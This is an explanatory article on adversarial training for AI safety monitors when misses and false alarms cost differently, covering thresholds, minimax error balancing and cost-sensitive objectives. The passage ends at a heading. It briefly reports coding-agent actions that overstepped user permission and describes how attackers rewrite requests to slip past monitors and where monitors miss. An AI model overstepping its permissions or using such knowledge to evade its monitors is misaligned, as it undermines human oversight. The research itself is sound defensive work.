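# Adversarial training when misses and false alarms have different costs

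## Misses, false alarms and adversarial training

A monitor is a classifier that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and flags those it classifies as harmful. A miss is a harmful case that it fails to flag, and a false alarm is a benign case that it flags. Adversarial training hardens classifiers against deliberate attack. Developers search for inputs that the model gets wrong and train it on them. The standard version gives both kinds of error the same weight, but in much security work they deserve different weights, because passing a malicious program as safe does more damage than quarantining a safe one. Researchers disagree about where in the process to account for that difference.

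### Monitors and their error rates

Google DeepMind uses monitors to screen the prompts users send to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is meant to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. It is a probe, a small classifier that takes the large model's internal activations as input. The probe gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a chosen threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the usual answer. These harmful requests are hard to detect because they look much like the everyday questions of people who defend networks.

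Anthropic also monitors actions in Claude Code, its programming agent, where a classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other risky steps before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures that classifier by two rates. The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign cases that it flags. Because each rate is computed within only one of these groups, neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

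Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and is instructed to err towards blocking. It stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had overstepped what the user allowed. The second stage uses more reasoning to review whatever the first has flagged. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Each such pair of rates is called an operating point. The 17% rests on only about nine actions, because the set of overstepping actions held just 52.

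A developer can change a scoring model's operating point by moving the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful cases but also flags more benign ones. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016), an encyclopedia entry, gives an example with ten positive and ten negative cases, which here can stand for harmful and benign. A threshold of 0.5 misses three harmful cases and flags three benign ones. Raising it to 0.65 adds one miss and removes two false alarms. All the operating points a model can reach this way form its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from signal detection. Only a change in the scores, through training or a better model, can move the curve.

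### What an error costs

Choosing a point on the curve takes some view of what the errors cost. Write C_miss for the cost of one miss and C_fa for the cost of one false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. The average cost per case is then

$$C_{\text{miss}} \times \text{base rate} \times \text{miss rate} \;+\; C_{\text{fa}} \times (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

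The formula is an old one. Speaker-recognition engineers call it a detection cost function, and Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has endorsed it for its evaluations since 1996. (In that field the labels turn round, and a miss is a genuine speaker whom the system rejects.)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, along with money. The paper shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged, so only the cost ratio, C_miss divided by C_fa, matters. A ratio of 99 means one miss does as much damage as 99 false alarms.

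The formula also gives a rule for each single case. Suppose a case is harmful with probability p. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is benign, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa. Letting it pass is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper whenever

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{fa}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

When misses and false alarms cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use this threshold. When a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so a monitor that follows the rule will flag many cases that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

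The rule depends on accurate costs, which are hard to obtain. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, write that assigning costs is "sometimes difficult or immoral", and that experts in most applications cannot easily supply them. It can even be unclear which error is worse. Feng and colleagues treat a missed diagnosis of severe disease as worse than a needless scare, but consider losing a real email much worse than letting spam through. The Gemini team likewise gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when it chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. A cost ratio well above 1 is therefore an assumption about a particular deployment, even if it comes naturally to anyone thinking about catastrophic misuse.

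### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign cases and 4 for harmful ones. Flach uses the same model with means 2 apart, so the monitor here is much better at separating the two. Suppose also that half of all cases are harmful.

Without information about costs, the sensible threshold is halfway between the means, at 2. At that threshold, the monitor misses 2.3% of harmful cases and flags 2.3% of benign ones. An operating point where the two rates are equal is called an equal-error solution.

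If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the rule above sets the best threshold at the score where a case has a 1% chance of being harmful. With equal numbers of each class, a case with score s is harmful with probability 1/(1 + e^(8 − 4s)). This is 50% at a score of 2 and 1% at 0.85, so the threshold is 0.85. Misses drop to 0.08% and false alarms rise to 19.7%. The table compares this threshold with others, using costs of 1 unit for a false alarm and 99 for a miss.

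| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 7,854 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1,138 |
| 0.85 | 0.08% | 19.7% | 139 |
| 0 | 0.003% | 50% | 252 |

Lowering the threshold from the equal-error point to 0.85 cuts the cost to about an eighth, even though the monitor makes more than four times as many mistakes. Lowering it further does not help, because by a threshold of 0 there are hardly any misses left to prevent and false alarms keep increasing.

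The example depends on its even split between harmful and benign cases. The cutoff at a 1% probability of harm is the same at any base rate, but the corresponding score rises as harm becomes rarer. A base rate of 1% would exactly cancel the cost ratio of 99 and return the best threshold to 2.

### How adversarial training works

The example so far has no attacker in it. Real monitors face people who rewrite a harmful request until it scores low, and ordinary training does not prepare a classifier for that, since it minimises the average loss on examples as they come. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one example.)

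Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective that has since become standard:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

Here x_i is the i-th of n training inputs, y_i its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to an input. For images, S usually limits how much each pixel can change. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change to each example that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on these worst cases. Training alternates between the two steps, so each new round of attacks targets the updated model.

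For neural networks, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the permitted set if it falls outside. Runs from many random starting points ended at very similar losses, which they took as evidence that the method comes close to the highest loss any gradient-based method could find. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

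*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes adversarial training as effective but lists severely degraded performance on unperturbed data as its well-known drawback. Researchers disagree about how much of this degradation is unavoidable. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that if a classifier can take any shape, which real networks cannot, its decision boundary need not be far from the ideal one. The distance is at most proportional to the attacker's budget when the ideal boundary is smooth, and to the square root of the budget when it has corners.

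Text has no pixels to adjust, so people often do the inner search for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier scored as safe. The team retrained it on those sentences, then ran two more rounds, one with machine-made paraphrases and one in which a tool suggested word swaps to the contractors. Contractors using that tool took 13 minutes on average to fool the classifier before adversarial training and 26 minutes after it. With the threshold set very low, at a score of about 0.2%, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets in the test set and flagged 24.5% of the harmless ones. That false-alarm rate was acceptable because the story generator could try another sentence.

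A company can run the same search-and-repair cycle without retraining anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in coding sessions, and Anthropic hardened its classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the hardened classifier, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from distinguishing attacks from harmless actions more accurately and how much came from flagging more actions overall.

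### Where the symmetry enters

Nothing in the standard formula mentions misses or false alarms. The symmetry shows once there are only two classes. Let A be the set of inputs that the monitor flags. If the loss simply counts errors, then, as Morris and colleagues write it, the objective becomes

$$\min_{A} \; \rho_0(A^{\varepsilon}) + \rho_1\big((A^{c})^{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The first term is the share of all cases that are benign and lie inside the flagged region or within a distance ε of it, close enough for an attacker to push them in. The second is the share that are harmful and lie in the unflagged region or within ε of it. Both terms have a weight of one, so misses and false alarms count equally. Both also use the same ε, so the training assumes an attacker who works as hard to get benign cases flagged as to get harmful ones missed. Multiplying the second term by 99 would make a miss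 count 99 times as much as a false alarm. Setting ε to zero in the first term would restrict the training to attackers who try to hide harmful cases.

If an attacker in the worked example can shift any score by up to 1 in whichever direction causes a mistake, benign scores behave as if their mean were 1, and harmful scores as if theirs were 3. Both error rates rise from 2.3% to 15.9%, but the threshold with the fewest errors is still 2, so training against this attacker gives no reason to lower it towards 0.85.

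Weighting every error equally can still produce unequal error rates. The two rates are equal in the worked example because the classes are the same size and their scores have the same spread. When one class is much larger, its errors dominate the sum, so training reduces its error rate at the expense of the other's. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) studies this in data with many rare classes and finds that the skewed objective leaves some classes less robust than others. In a monitor's training data, the rare class is often the harmful one, and the standard objective then tends to produce a higher rate of misses than of false alarms. Minimising the larger of the two error rates instead usually makes them equal.

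Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, objected early to methods that place "equal emphasis on every adversarial transformation", on the ground that only some of the resulting mistakes are worth anything to an attacker. There are five main views on what to do instead, or on whether to do anything:

- Balance the two error rates on purpose, so that neither a wrong guess about costs nor an unexpected base rate can make the monitor fail badly.
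- Put the costs into the training loss, as Zhang and Evans do with a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of mistaking each class for each other class.
- Set a ceiling on the miss rate and minimise false alarms beneath it, which requires no cost figures.
- Train only against one-sided attacks, those that make harmful cases look benign, since, as Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, point out, spammers never try to get a message classed as spam.
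- Train symmetrically and move the threshold afterwards, which extends to adversarial training the advice that Elkan gave for ordinary classifiers: learn from the data as they are and apply the costs when making the decision.

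## The case for balancing the two error rates

The cost formula needs a base rate, and the developer of a monitor seldom has a reliable one. Attackers may send thousands of harmful requests one week and almost none the next, so a threshold that works well one week can work badly the next. When statisticians don't know the base rate, their standard approach is to pick the rule whose worst result, over every possible base rate, is the least bad. With two classes and equal costs, that rule makes the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal, which is the main reason to balance errors on purpose. Ordinary adversarial training is also called "minimax", but it solves a different problem.

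### A game over the base rate

An introductory post, *binary minimax hypothesis testing* (2014), presents the choice of a decision rule as a game. The designer commits to a rule and shows it to an opponent, who then picks the base rate at which the rule does worst. The opponent can be imaginary and stand for the designer's ignorance of the true base rate, since the rule can't do worse at the true rate than at the one the opponent picks.

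Suppose first that misses and false alarms cost the same. Write m for the miss rate, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the base rate. The share of all cases that the monitor gets wrong is

$$\pi m + (1-\pi) f.$$

The proof in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2016), lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, starts from the fact that, for any fixed rule, the overall error rate is a straight line in π, the share of cases that are harmful. The line runs from the false-alarm rate f, when no case is harmful, to the miss rate m, when every case is. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the opponent makes every case harmful if m is larger and every case benign if f is larger. The monitor's worst error rate is therefore the larger of the two.

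The defender therefore has to make the larger rate as small as possible. The defender can do this by lowering the threshold when misses are more frequent and raising it when false alarms are more frequent. No further improvement is possible once the two rates are equal. The line is then flat, and the opponent's choice makes no difference.

In the worked example, suppose an attacker rewrites harmful requests so that their scores drop by 1, to a mean of 3, and leaves benign traffic alone. The old threshold of 2 still flags 2.3% of benign cases, but misses rise from 2.3% to 15.9%. In this simple model, minimax retraining only means moving the threshold, in this case to 1.5, halfway between the two means. Both error rates are then 6.7%. The table shows how many mistakes each threshold produces per 1,000 cases as the base rate changes.

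| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Mistakes, 1% harmful | Mistakes, 50% harmful | Mistakes, 99% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 24 | 91 | 157 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 157 | 91 | 24 |

No rule has a worst case below 6.7%. When half of all cases are harmful, a threshold of 1.5 makes fewer mistakes than any other rule, and it gets 6.7% of cases wrong. With an even split, the share of cases a rule gets wrong is the average of its two error rates, so the larger of the two must be at least 6.7% for any rule.

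The even split matters here because it is the least favourable base rate, the one at which the lowest achievable error is highest. A defender who knew that only 1% of cases were harmful could get the error down to 0.6%, mainly by flagging very little. The lowest achievable error rises to 3.4% when 10% of cases are harmful and 6.7% when half are, then falls again. IISc proves that this curve is always concave, so it has a single peak, and that its slope comes from the difference between the two error rates of the best rule at each point. At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero, so the two rates are equal. Schniter (2002), in *Minimax Risk and Rule*, uses this to find the least favourable base rate by working out the best rule for each base rate and then looking for the one at which the rule's two error rates are equal.

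The recipe can fail when a monitor's scores take only a few values, because the available thresholds may jump over the equal-error point. Suppose one threshold gives 10% misses and 2% false alarms, and the next lower one gives 4% and 6%. Schniter's remedy is to choose between them at random. Using the higher threshold for a random fifth of cases and the lower one for the rest gives 5.2% of each error, which is below the larger error rate of either threshold alone. The two error rates also need not match when the least favourable base rate is 0% or 100%. The least favourable rate can only be that extreme if correct decisions have costs of their own, such as the time a reviewer spends on a rightly flagged case.

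### When a miss costs more

Now suppose a miss costs 99 units and a false alarm costs 1. A harmful case then costs the defender 99m on average and a benign case costs f, and the opponent compares those two figures instead of the error rates. At a threshold of 1.5 they are 6.6 and 0.07, so the opponent would send only harmful cases. The defender's best reply is to set the threshold at about 0.33, where 99m equals f. The monitor then misses 0.4% of harmful cases and flags 37% of benign ones. The cost is about 372 units per 1,000 cases at every base rate, and the least favourable base rate drops to about 25%.

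With half of all cases harmful, the threshold of 1.5, which keeps the error rates equal, costs 3,340 units per 1,000 cases. That is nine times as much as the threshold that equalises the expected costs of the two errors. A developer who accepts the minimax argument and believes that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should equalise expected costs rather than error rates.

Ignorance about the costs themselves can bring equal rates back. The expected cost per case is a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Dividing it by the total of the two weights gives

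$$w\,m + (1-w)\,f, \qquad w = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}{C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi + C_{\text{fa}}\,(1-\pi)}.$$

This has the same form as the first formula, with w in place of π. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, the best protection is again to make the two rates equal. In practice w is very hard to estimate, because it depends on both the base rate and the cost ratio, and both are uncertain. A team that puts the cost ratio between 10 and 1,000 and the base rate between 0.01% and 10% knows only that w lies between 0.1% and 99%.

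This argument depends heavily on the division. Dividing puts each scenario on its own scale, so a failure counts no more where misses do great harm than where they do little. If the team leaves the costs undivided and measures them in false alarms, the worst case is a cost ratio of 1,000 with a base rate of 10%. The threshold that limits the damage is then about −0.07, where the monitor flags more than half of all benign cases. Uncertainty about costs therefore favours equal error rates only if the team cares about proportional losses. If it cares about absolute losses, the same uncertainty favours accepting many more false alarms.

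### What adversarial training does instead

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the many variants of adversarial training as min-max problems. In the standard objective, the opponent alters individual inputs to maximise the loss, and the developer minimises the average loss. The opponent cannot change how many cases come from each class, so the min-max form does not by itself equalise errors between classes.

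When half the training cases are harmful, minimising the average error also puts the attacked monitor's threshold at 1.5. The two methods agree here because the two classes happen to have the same size and shape. If only 10% of the training cases were harmful, minimising the average error would put the threshold at 2.23, with 22% misses and 1.3% false alarms.

Making the classes the same size does not guarantee balanced error rates either. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs, one more spread out than the other. The best linear classifier already makes more mistakes on the spread-out class, and they prove that adversarial training makes this worse. An attacker who pushes every input towards the boundary in effect moves the centres of the two classes closer together. The boundary with the fewest total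 mistakes then shifts towards the spread-out class, because the compact class has more cases in the space between them.

For spreads of 1 and 2, centres 6 apart and an attack of size 1, their formulas give error rates on unaltered inputs of 1.3% for the compact class and 3.0% for the spread-out one. Adversarial training changes these rates to 0.4% and 4.7%. Even under attack, the spread-out class's error rate rises from 8.3% to 12.1%, but the average falls because the compact class's rate drops from 11.0% to 4.8%. In a monitor, this effect would add misses if harmful requests were the more varied class, and false alarms if benign traffic were more varied.

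Xu and colleagues found similar gaps in neural networks trained on CIFAR10, which has the same number of photos in each of its ten classes. Their attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The table gives error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| Class | Unaltered photos, ordinary training | Unaltered photos, adversarial training | Attacked photos, adversarial training |
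|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

On unaltered photos, the accuracy gap between cats and cars tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. The ordinary network got every attacked photo wrong, so adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for all four classes, but by 66 points for cars and only 17 for cats.

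Differences in accuracy between classes seem to come from the data. Benz and colleagues compared several network designs and found that nearly the same CIFAR10 classes did badly in all of them. Changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made little difference. They suggest that networks do badly on cats and dogs because the two look alike. Ordinary networks already had these gaps between classes, and adversarial training usually widened them.

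A model's weakest class can be better protected even when the gap between its classes is wider. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) audited 17 publicly available robust models for CIFAR10. It gave each class a robustness score based on a lower bound on how much an attacker must change a photo to alter the model's answer. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other 4. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. The model with the highest accuracy under attack had a wider gap than the model with the lowest, but its weakest class scored 0.283, compared with 0.039 for the other model's weakest class. Its scores were also less unequal relative to their average, with a Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of 0.135, compared with 0.218.

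None of these photo classes corresponds to harmful or benign traffic, so we can't use the experiments to predict which error a monitor will make more often. But they do refute the general claim that adversarial training balances errors.

### Training for the weakest class

Developers who want balance have to add it to the objective. Xu and colleagues required that no class's error exceed the average by more than a set margin, such as 5 percentage points. During training, their algorithm repeatedly measures each class's error on held-out photos. When a class exceeds the limit, the algorithm can give that class's errors more weight in the loss, train the class against larger attacks, or do both.

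Reweighting alone cut the worst class's error on unaltered photos from 33.8% to 22.5%, while the average error rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. It was less effective under attack. In a separate test, giving more weight to deer photos that the network classified correctly but an attacker could flip reduced that kind of error, but the network then got more unaltered deer photos wrong. Combining reweighting with larger attacks during training worked best under attack, lowering the worst class's error from 82.7% to 69.5%.

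Shah and colleagues list the methods that followed. Wei and colleagues (2023) adapt the strength of the attack to each class, and Li and Liu (2023) directly optimise the robustness of the worst class. Zhang and colleagues (2024) use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst of a range of possible data distributions. Jin and colleagues (2025) penalise a measure of how badly the network confuses classes under attack. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a method that regularises the margins between classes.

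In *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, Choi and Seo (2025) train a neural network through the game over the base rate. The opponent chooses how much each class counts and never alters a photo. Training alternates between the network and the opponent.

The network trains on 80% of the data. Before computing the loss, the algorithm lowers the network's output for any class that the opponent has weighted above its share of the training data. The network then has to favour that class more strongly to get a low loss. Multiplying the loss by the class's weight works less well, because a large network soon fits every training example and drives the loss so close to zero that multiplying it changes little.

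The opponent uses the other 20% to find the worst-performing classes. It then moves the weights a small step towards them:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \alpha\,(u_t - \pi_t).$$

Here π_t is the list of class weights at step t, u_t divides all the weight equally among the worst classes, and α is the step size, which Choi and Seo set to 0.01. Earlier methods adjusted the weights using estimates of each class's error rate, which are unreliable for classes with few examples. Identifying the worst class is easier, because it is often much worse than the rest. In a simulation with 16 examples per class, the three selected classes included the true worst one more than 99% of the time. At the end, the network trains on all the data with the weights fixed.

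In the hardest CIFAR10 test, half of the classes kept only 1% of their photos. The table compares accuracy on the worst class with average accuracy over all ten. Among the rival methods, logit adjustment had the highest accuracy on the worst class. It shifts the network's outputs according to class size and does not use an adversary.

| Method | Worst class | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2% | 56.8% |
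| Earlier minimax method | 27.4% | 64.5% |
| Logit adjustment | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| Choi and Seo | 51.5% | 65.9% |

The method did less well when the imbalance was mild. In a test where the rarest class kept a tenth of its photos, it reached 74.5% on the worst class and 81.1% on average. A rival method that enforces wider margins around rare classes reached 76.9% and 86.0%.

The method also narrowed the accuracy gaps between classes but did not eliminate them. In one run of the hardest test, accuracy ranged from 50.7% for deer to 79.9% for cars. Some inequality is to be expected with more than two classes, because the opponent can give an easy class no weight, and the minimax solution then leaves that class with fewer errors than the others.

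Developers can also balance the two error rates after training. *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* (Gilet et al.) describes a minimax rule that they can attach to a trained network.

### What balancing costs

The effect of balancing on average accuracy varies widely. In the hardest test, Choi and Seo's method was 10 points more accurate than logit adjustment on the worst class but 6 points less accurate on average. The combined method of Xu and colleagues raised the average error on unaltered CIFAR10 photos from 15.5% to 17.0% but lowered the average error under attack from 56.4% to 52.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed digits, it lowered both averages as well as the errors of the worst class, which suggests that the original training had left room for improvement.

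A monitor that is already on its best possible ROC curve has no such room. In the attacked example, if 1% of cases are harmful, the equal-error threshold produces 67 mistakes per 1,000 cases, while the rule that minimizes total mistakes produces about 6. But that rule misses 51% of harmful cases, so when harm is rare, a loss of overall accuracy is weak evidence against balancing.

The equal-cost threshold protects against every possible base rate, but when harm is rare it leads to a much higher cost than necessary. If a miss costs 99 units, this threshold costs 372 units per 1,000 cases at any base rate. A defender who knew that 1% of cases were harmful could reduce the cost to 132 units, and one who knew that the figure was 0.1% could reduce it to 35.

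Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2020) warn in *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* that the usual minimax rule can be too pessimistic when the least favourable base rate is unrealistic. Their method lets experts set bounds on how common each class can be, and guards only against the mixes within those bounds. If the defender in the example is sure that harmful cases never exceed 1% of traffic, the guaranteed cost falls from 372 units to 132, and the best threshold goes back up to 1.5.

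Full protection makes the most sense when nobody can set such bounds and the mix can change faster than the defender can adjust the threshold. Purdue's *Session 19*, a set of lecture slides on radar, recommends a minimax test because engineers struggle to estimate how often a target will be present. The slides list the costs of the two errors as a separate difficulty, and the test assumes those costs are known. A monitor that faces occasional large attacks is in a similar position, as long as its developer includes the cost ratio in the game.

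The argument for balance is stronger when the classes are different kinds of harm. Benz and colleagues point out that an attacker can concentrate on whichever class is most vulnerable. If a monitor covers several kinds of harm and an attacker would settle for any of them, the attacker will choose the one the monitor catches least often. Developers therefore have reason to bring the miss rates for these harms closer together, whatever false-alarm rate they accept.

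## The case for putting costs into the training loss

A developer with even a rough idea of what each error costs has less reason to balance the error rates. The developer can instead build those costs into training, so that the model learns to avoid the costlier mistakes. The main methods for doing this with models under attack date from 2018 to 2022. Later work has mostly changed how developers certify robustness and how they choose the cost weights.

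### Spending capacity on costly mistakes

Zhang and Evans cite a 2019 proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues that, for some kinds of data, a classifier that makes even a fixed small share of ordinary errors cannot withstand every permitted change to every input. They argue that standard robust training uses a large part of a network's capacity to prevent mistakes that would gain an attacker nothing. A developer who stops requiring robustness against those mistakes frees capacity to prevent the ones that matter.

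Some misclassifications are harder to rule out than others. In a network trained for robustness on handwritten digits, Zhang and Evans could not rule out an attack that turned a 1 into a 9 for 0.26% of the 1s, or one that turned a 9 into a 4 for 10% of the 9s. Ten digits allow 90 such confusions. Zhang and Evans expected putting costs into the training loss to help most when only a few of these confusions carried a cost, and their results broadly matched.

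A monitor can make only two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, so setting the cost of one to zero removes half of the errors the network must learn to avoid under attack. When only one of the 90 possible confusions between digits matters, 89 are removed. The capacity argument should therefore be weaker for monitors. It also depends on the network being able to learn a better score once it can ignore attacks on benign cases. If the scores stay the same, changing the costs only moves the threshold.

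### The cost-sensitive robust objective

Zhang and Evans start with a cost matrix C. The entry C_jj′ is the cost to the developer when an attacker alters an input of class j so that the model labels it j′. The entry is zero if the developer does not care about that error. One of their matrices represents the case of a forger who changes the digits on a cheque. The cost of raising a digit is the square of the increase, so the cost of turning a 1 into a 7 is 36, and the cost of lowering a digit is zero.

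The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong one, and the label flips when an attacker pushes it below zero. Computing the lowest margin an attacker can reach is intractable for neural networks, so Zhang and Evans use a method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. It replaces each unit's bent response with a simpler region that contains it. The search then becomes a linear programme, and a second network computes a lower bound, J, on the solution. If J is positive, no permitted change can flip the label. An attack may or may not exist when J is negative, so training on J also guards against some impossible attacks.

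The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j} \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\,y_i=j} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j'} C_{jj'}\, e^{-J_{i,j'}}\Big).$$

N is the number of training examples, N_j the number in class j, and J_{i,j′} the bound on the margin between example i's true class and class j′. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs. The second penalises small or negative margins in proportion to the cost of confusing the two classes, so a confusion with zero cost adds nothing to it. The parameter α sets how much ordinary accuracy the developer will give up for robustness. When α is zero, the network trains as if there were no attacker.

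For a monitor, suppose that only misses under attack matter, and that each costs c. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N_h} \sum_{i\ \text{harmful}} \log\big(1 + c\,e^{-J_i}\big),$$

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and J_i bounds the harmful score minus the benign score. Because the second term averages over harmful cases alone, it keeps its full strength even when they are rare.

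Because the cost is inside the logarithm, it acts as a safety margin. The term c·e^(−J) equals e^(−(J − ln c)), so a cost of 99 is the same as subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6, from every margin. A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 without the cost, but with it the margin must reach 4.6 before the loss falls that low. That margin corresponds to a 99% probability of harm even after the worst attack. However large c is, the gradient of the loss with respect to one harmful example's margin never exceeds α/N_h in size, so α determines how strongly the harmful examples can influence training relative to the benign ones.

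Benign cases appear only in the first term, which has no attacker, so the model is not trained to resist attempts to trigger false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies such attacks on models that screen content. The first term also gives ordinary misses and ordinary false alarms the same weight. Zhang and Evans note that accidents and attacks are unlikely to have the same costs in real security work, since wrongly blocking a benign program has a cost even if no attacker gains from it. A developer could weight the first term separately.

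Applying costs only to errors on ordinary inputs does not protect a network against attack. When Zhang and Evans trained a network on the forger's costs without an attacker, it made fewer high-cost mistakes on normal digits, but its certified cost under attack was exactly the same as that of a network trained without costs.

In *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021) object that this method depends heavily on Wong and Kolter's technique and does not explain why costs change the robustness of each class. They instead combine a cost matrix with ordinary adversarial training, which gives up the guarantee. They argue that adversarial training pushes most convolutional weights towards zero and makes a few much larger, and that the cost matrix picks out the weights that determine the protected class. They accept that other classes may lose some accuracy.

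### Generating examples that cross the costly boundary

The simplest way to use costs is to multiply each example's loss by its cost. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compares this with drawing high-cost examples more often and with keeping only the 30%, 50% or 70% of each class with the highest costs. All of these methods have less effect once a large network fits every training example, which is why Choi and Seo adjust the network's outputs instead.

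Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep network early in training but matter less with each pass through the data, as long as the network can separate the classes. Penalising large parameters or using batch normalisation restored some of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves for linear classifiers that weights keep their influence if the loss on well-classified examples shrinks more slowly than exponentially, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially.

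In *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022) took a digit classifier with 100% training accuracy and continued to train it with a penalty on only one confusion, such as reading a 4 as a 9. They repeated this for each of the 90 possible confusions and saw no improvement over the original network.

Their remedy is to create new examples on which the network does make expensive mistakes. For an input x of class y and a costly wrong class z, the algorithm searches for the small change δ that most raises the probability of z. It then trains on the altered input with its correct label:

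$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{z} \tilde{c}(y_i, z)\, L\big(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i^{(z)},\, y_i\big) \Big].$$

Here c̃(y, z) is the cost of that confusion as a share of all the costs, and λ sets the weight of the altered examples. An optional setting first raises the costs to a power, which filters out small costs when there are many classes.

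The search starts from a trained network and alters only inputs that the network classifies correctly. It moves in small steps, rejects any step that lands in a third class, and stops as soon as the input crosses into class z. The examples therefore gather near the boundary that the developer wants to move. A faster version picks one confusion for each batch, with probability proportional to its cost.

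In a toy problem with three groups of points, Chen and colleagues assigned a cost only to classifying green points as blue. Ordinary training classified every training point correctly but put some green test points on the blue side. Training with the new examples moved the green-blue boundary into the blue region and hardly changed the other boundaries.

Chen and colleagues don't expect anyone to attack the model once it is in use. Their main example is a system that checks pills at a pharmacy, where giving a patient glipizide, which lowers blood sugar, instead of the sleep medicine trazodone is more dangerous than the reverse. But they prove that with two classes their method is a form of adversarial training, because raising the probability of the wrong class is the same as raising the loss. If only misses have a cost, the objective is the ordinary loss on all examples plus λ times the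 worst-case loss on harmful ones. This is close to Zhang and Evans's two-class objective, but it uses an actual search for attacks instead of a guaranteed bound.

### Attackers who count costs

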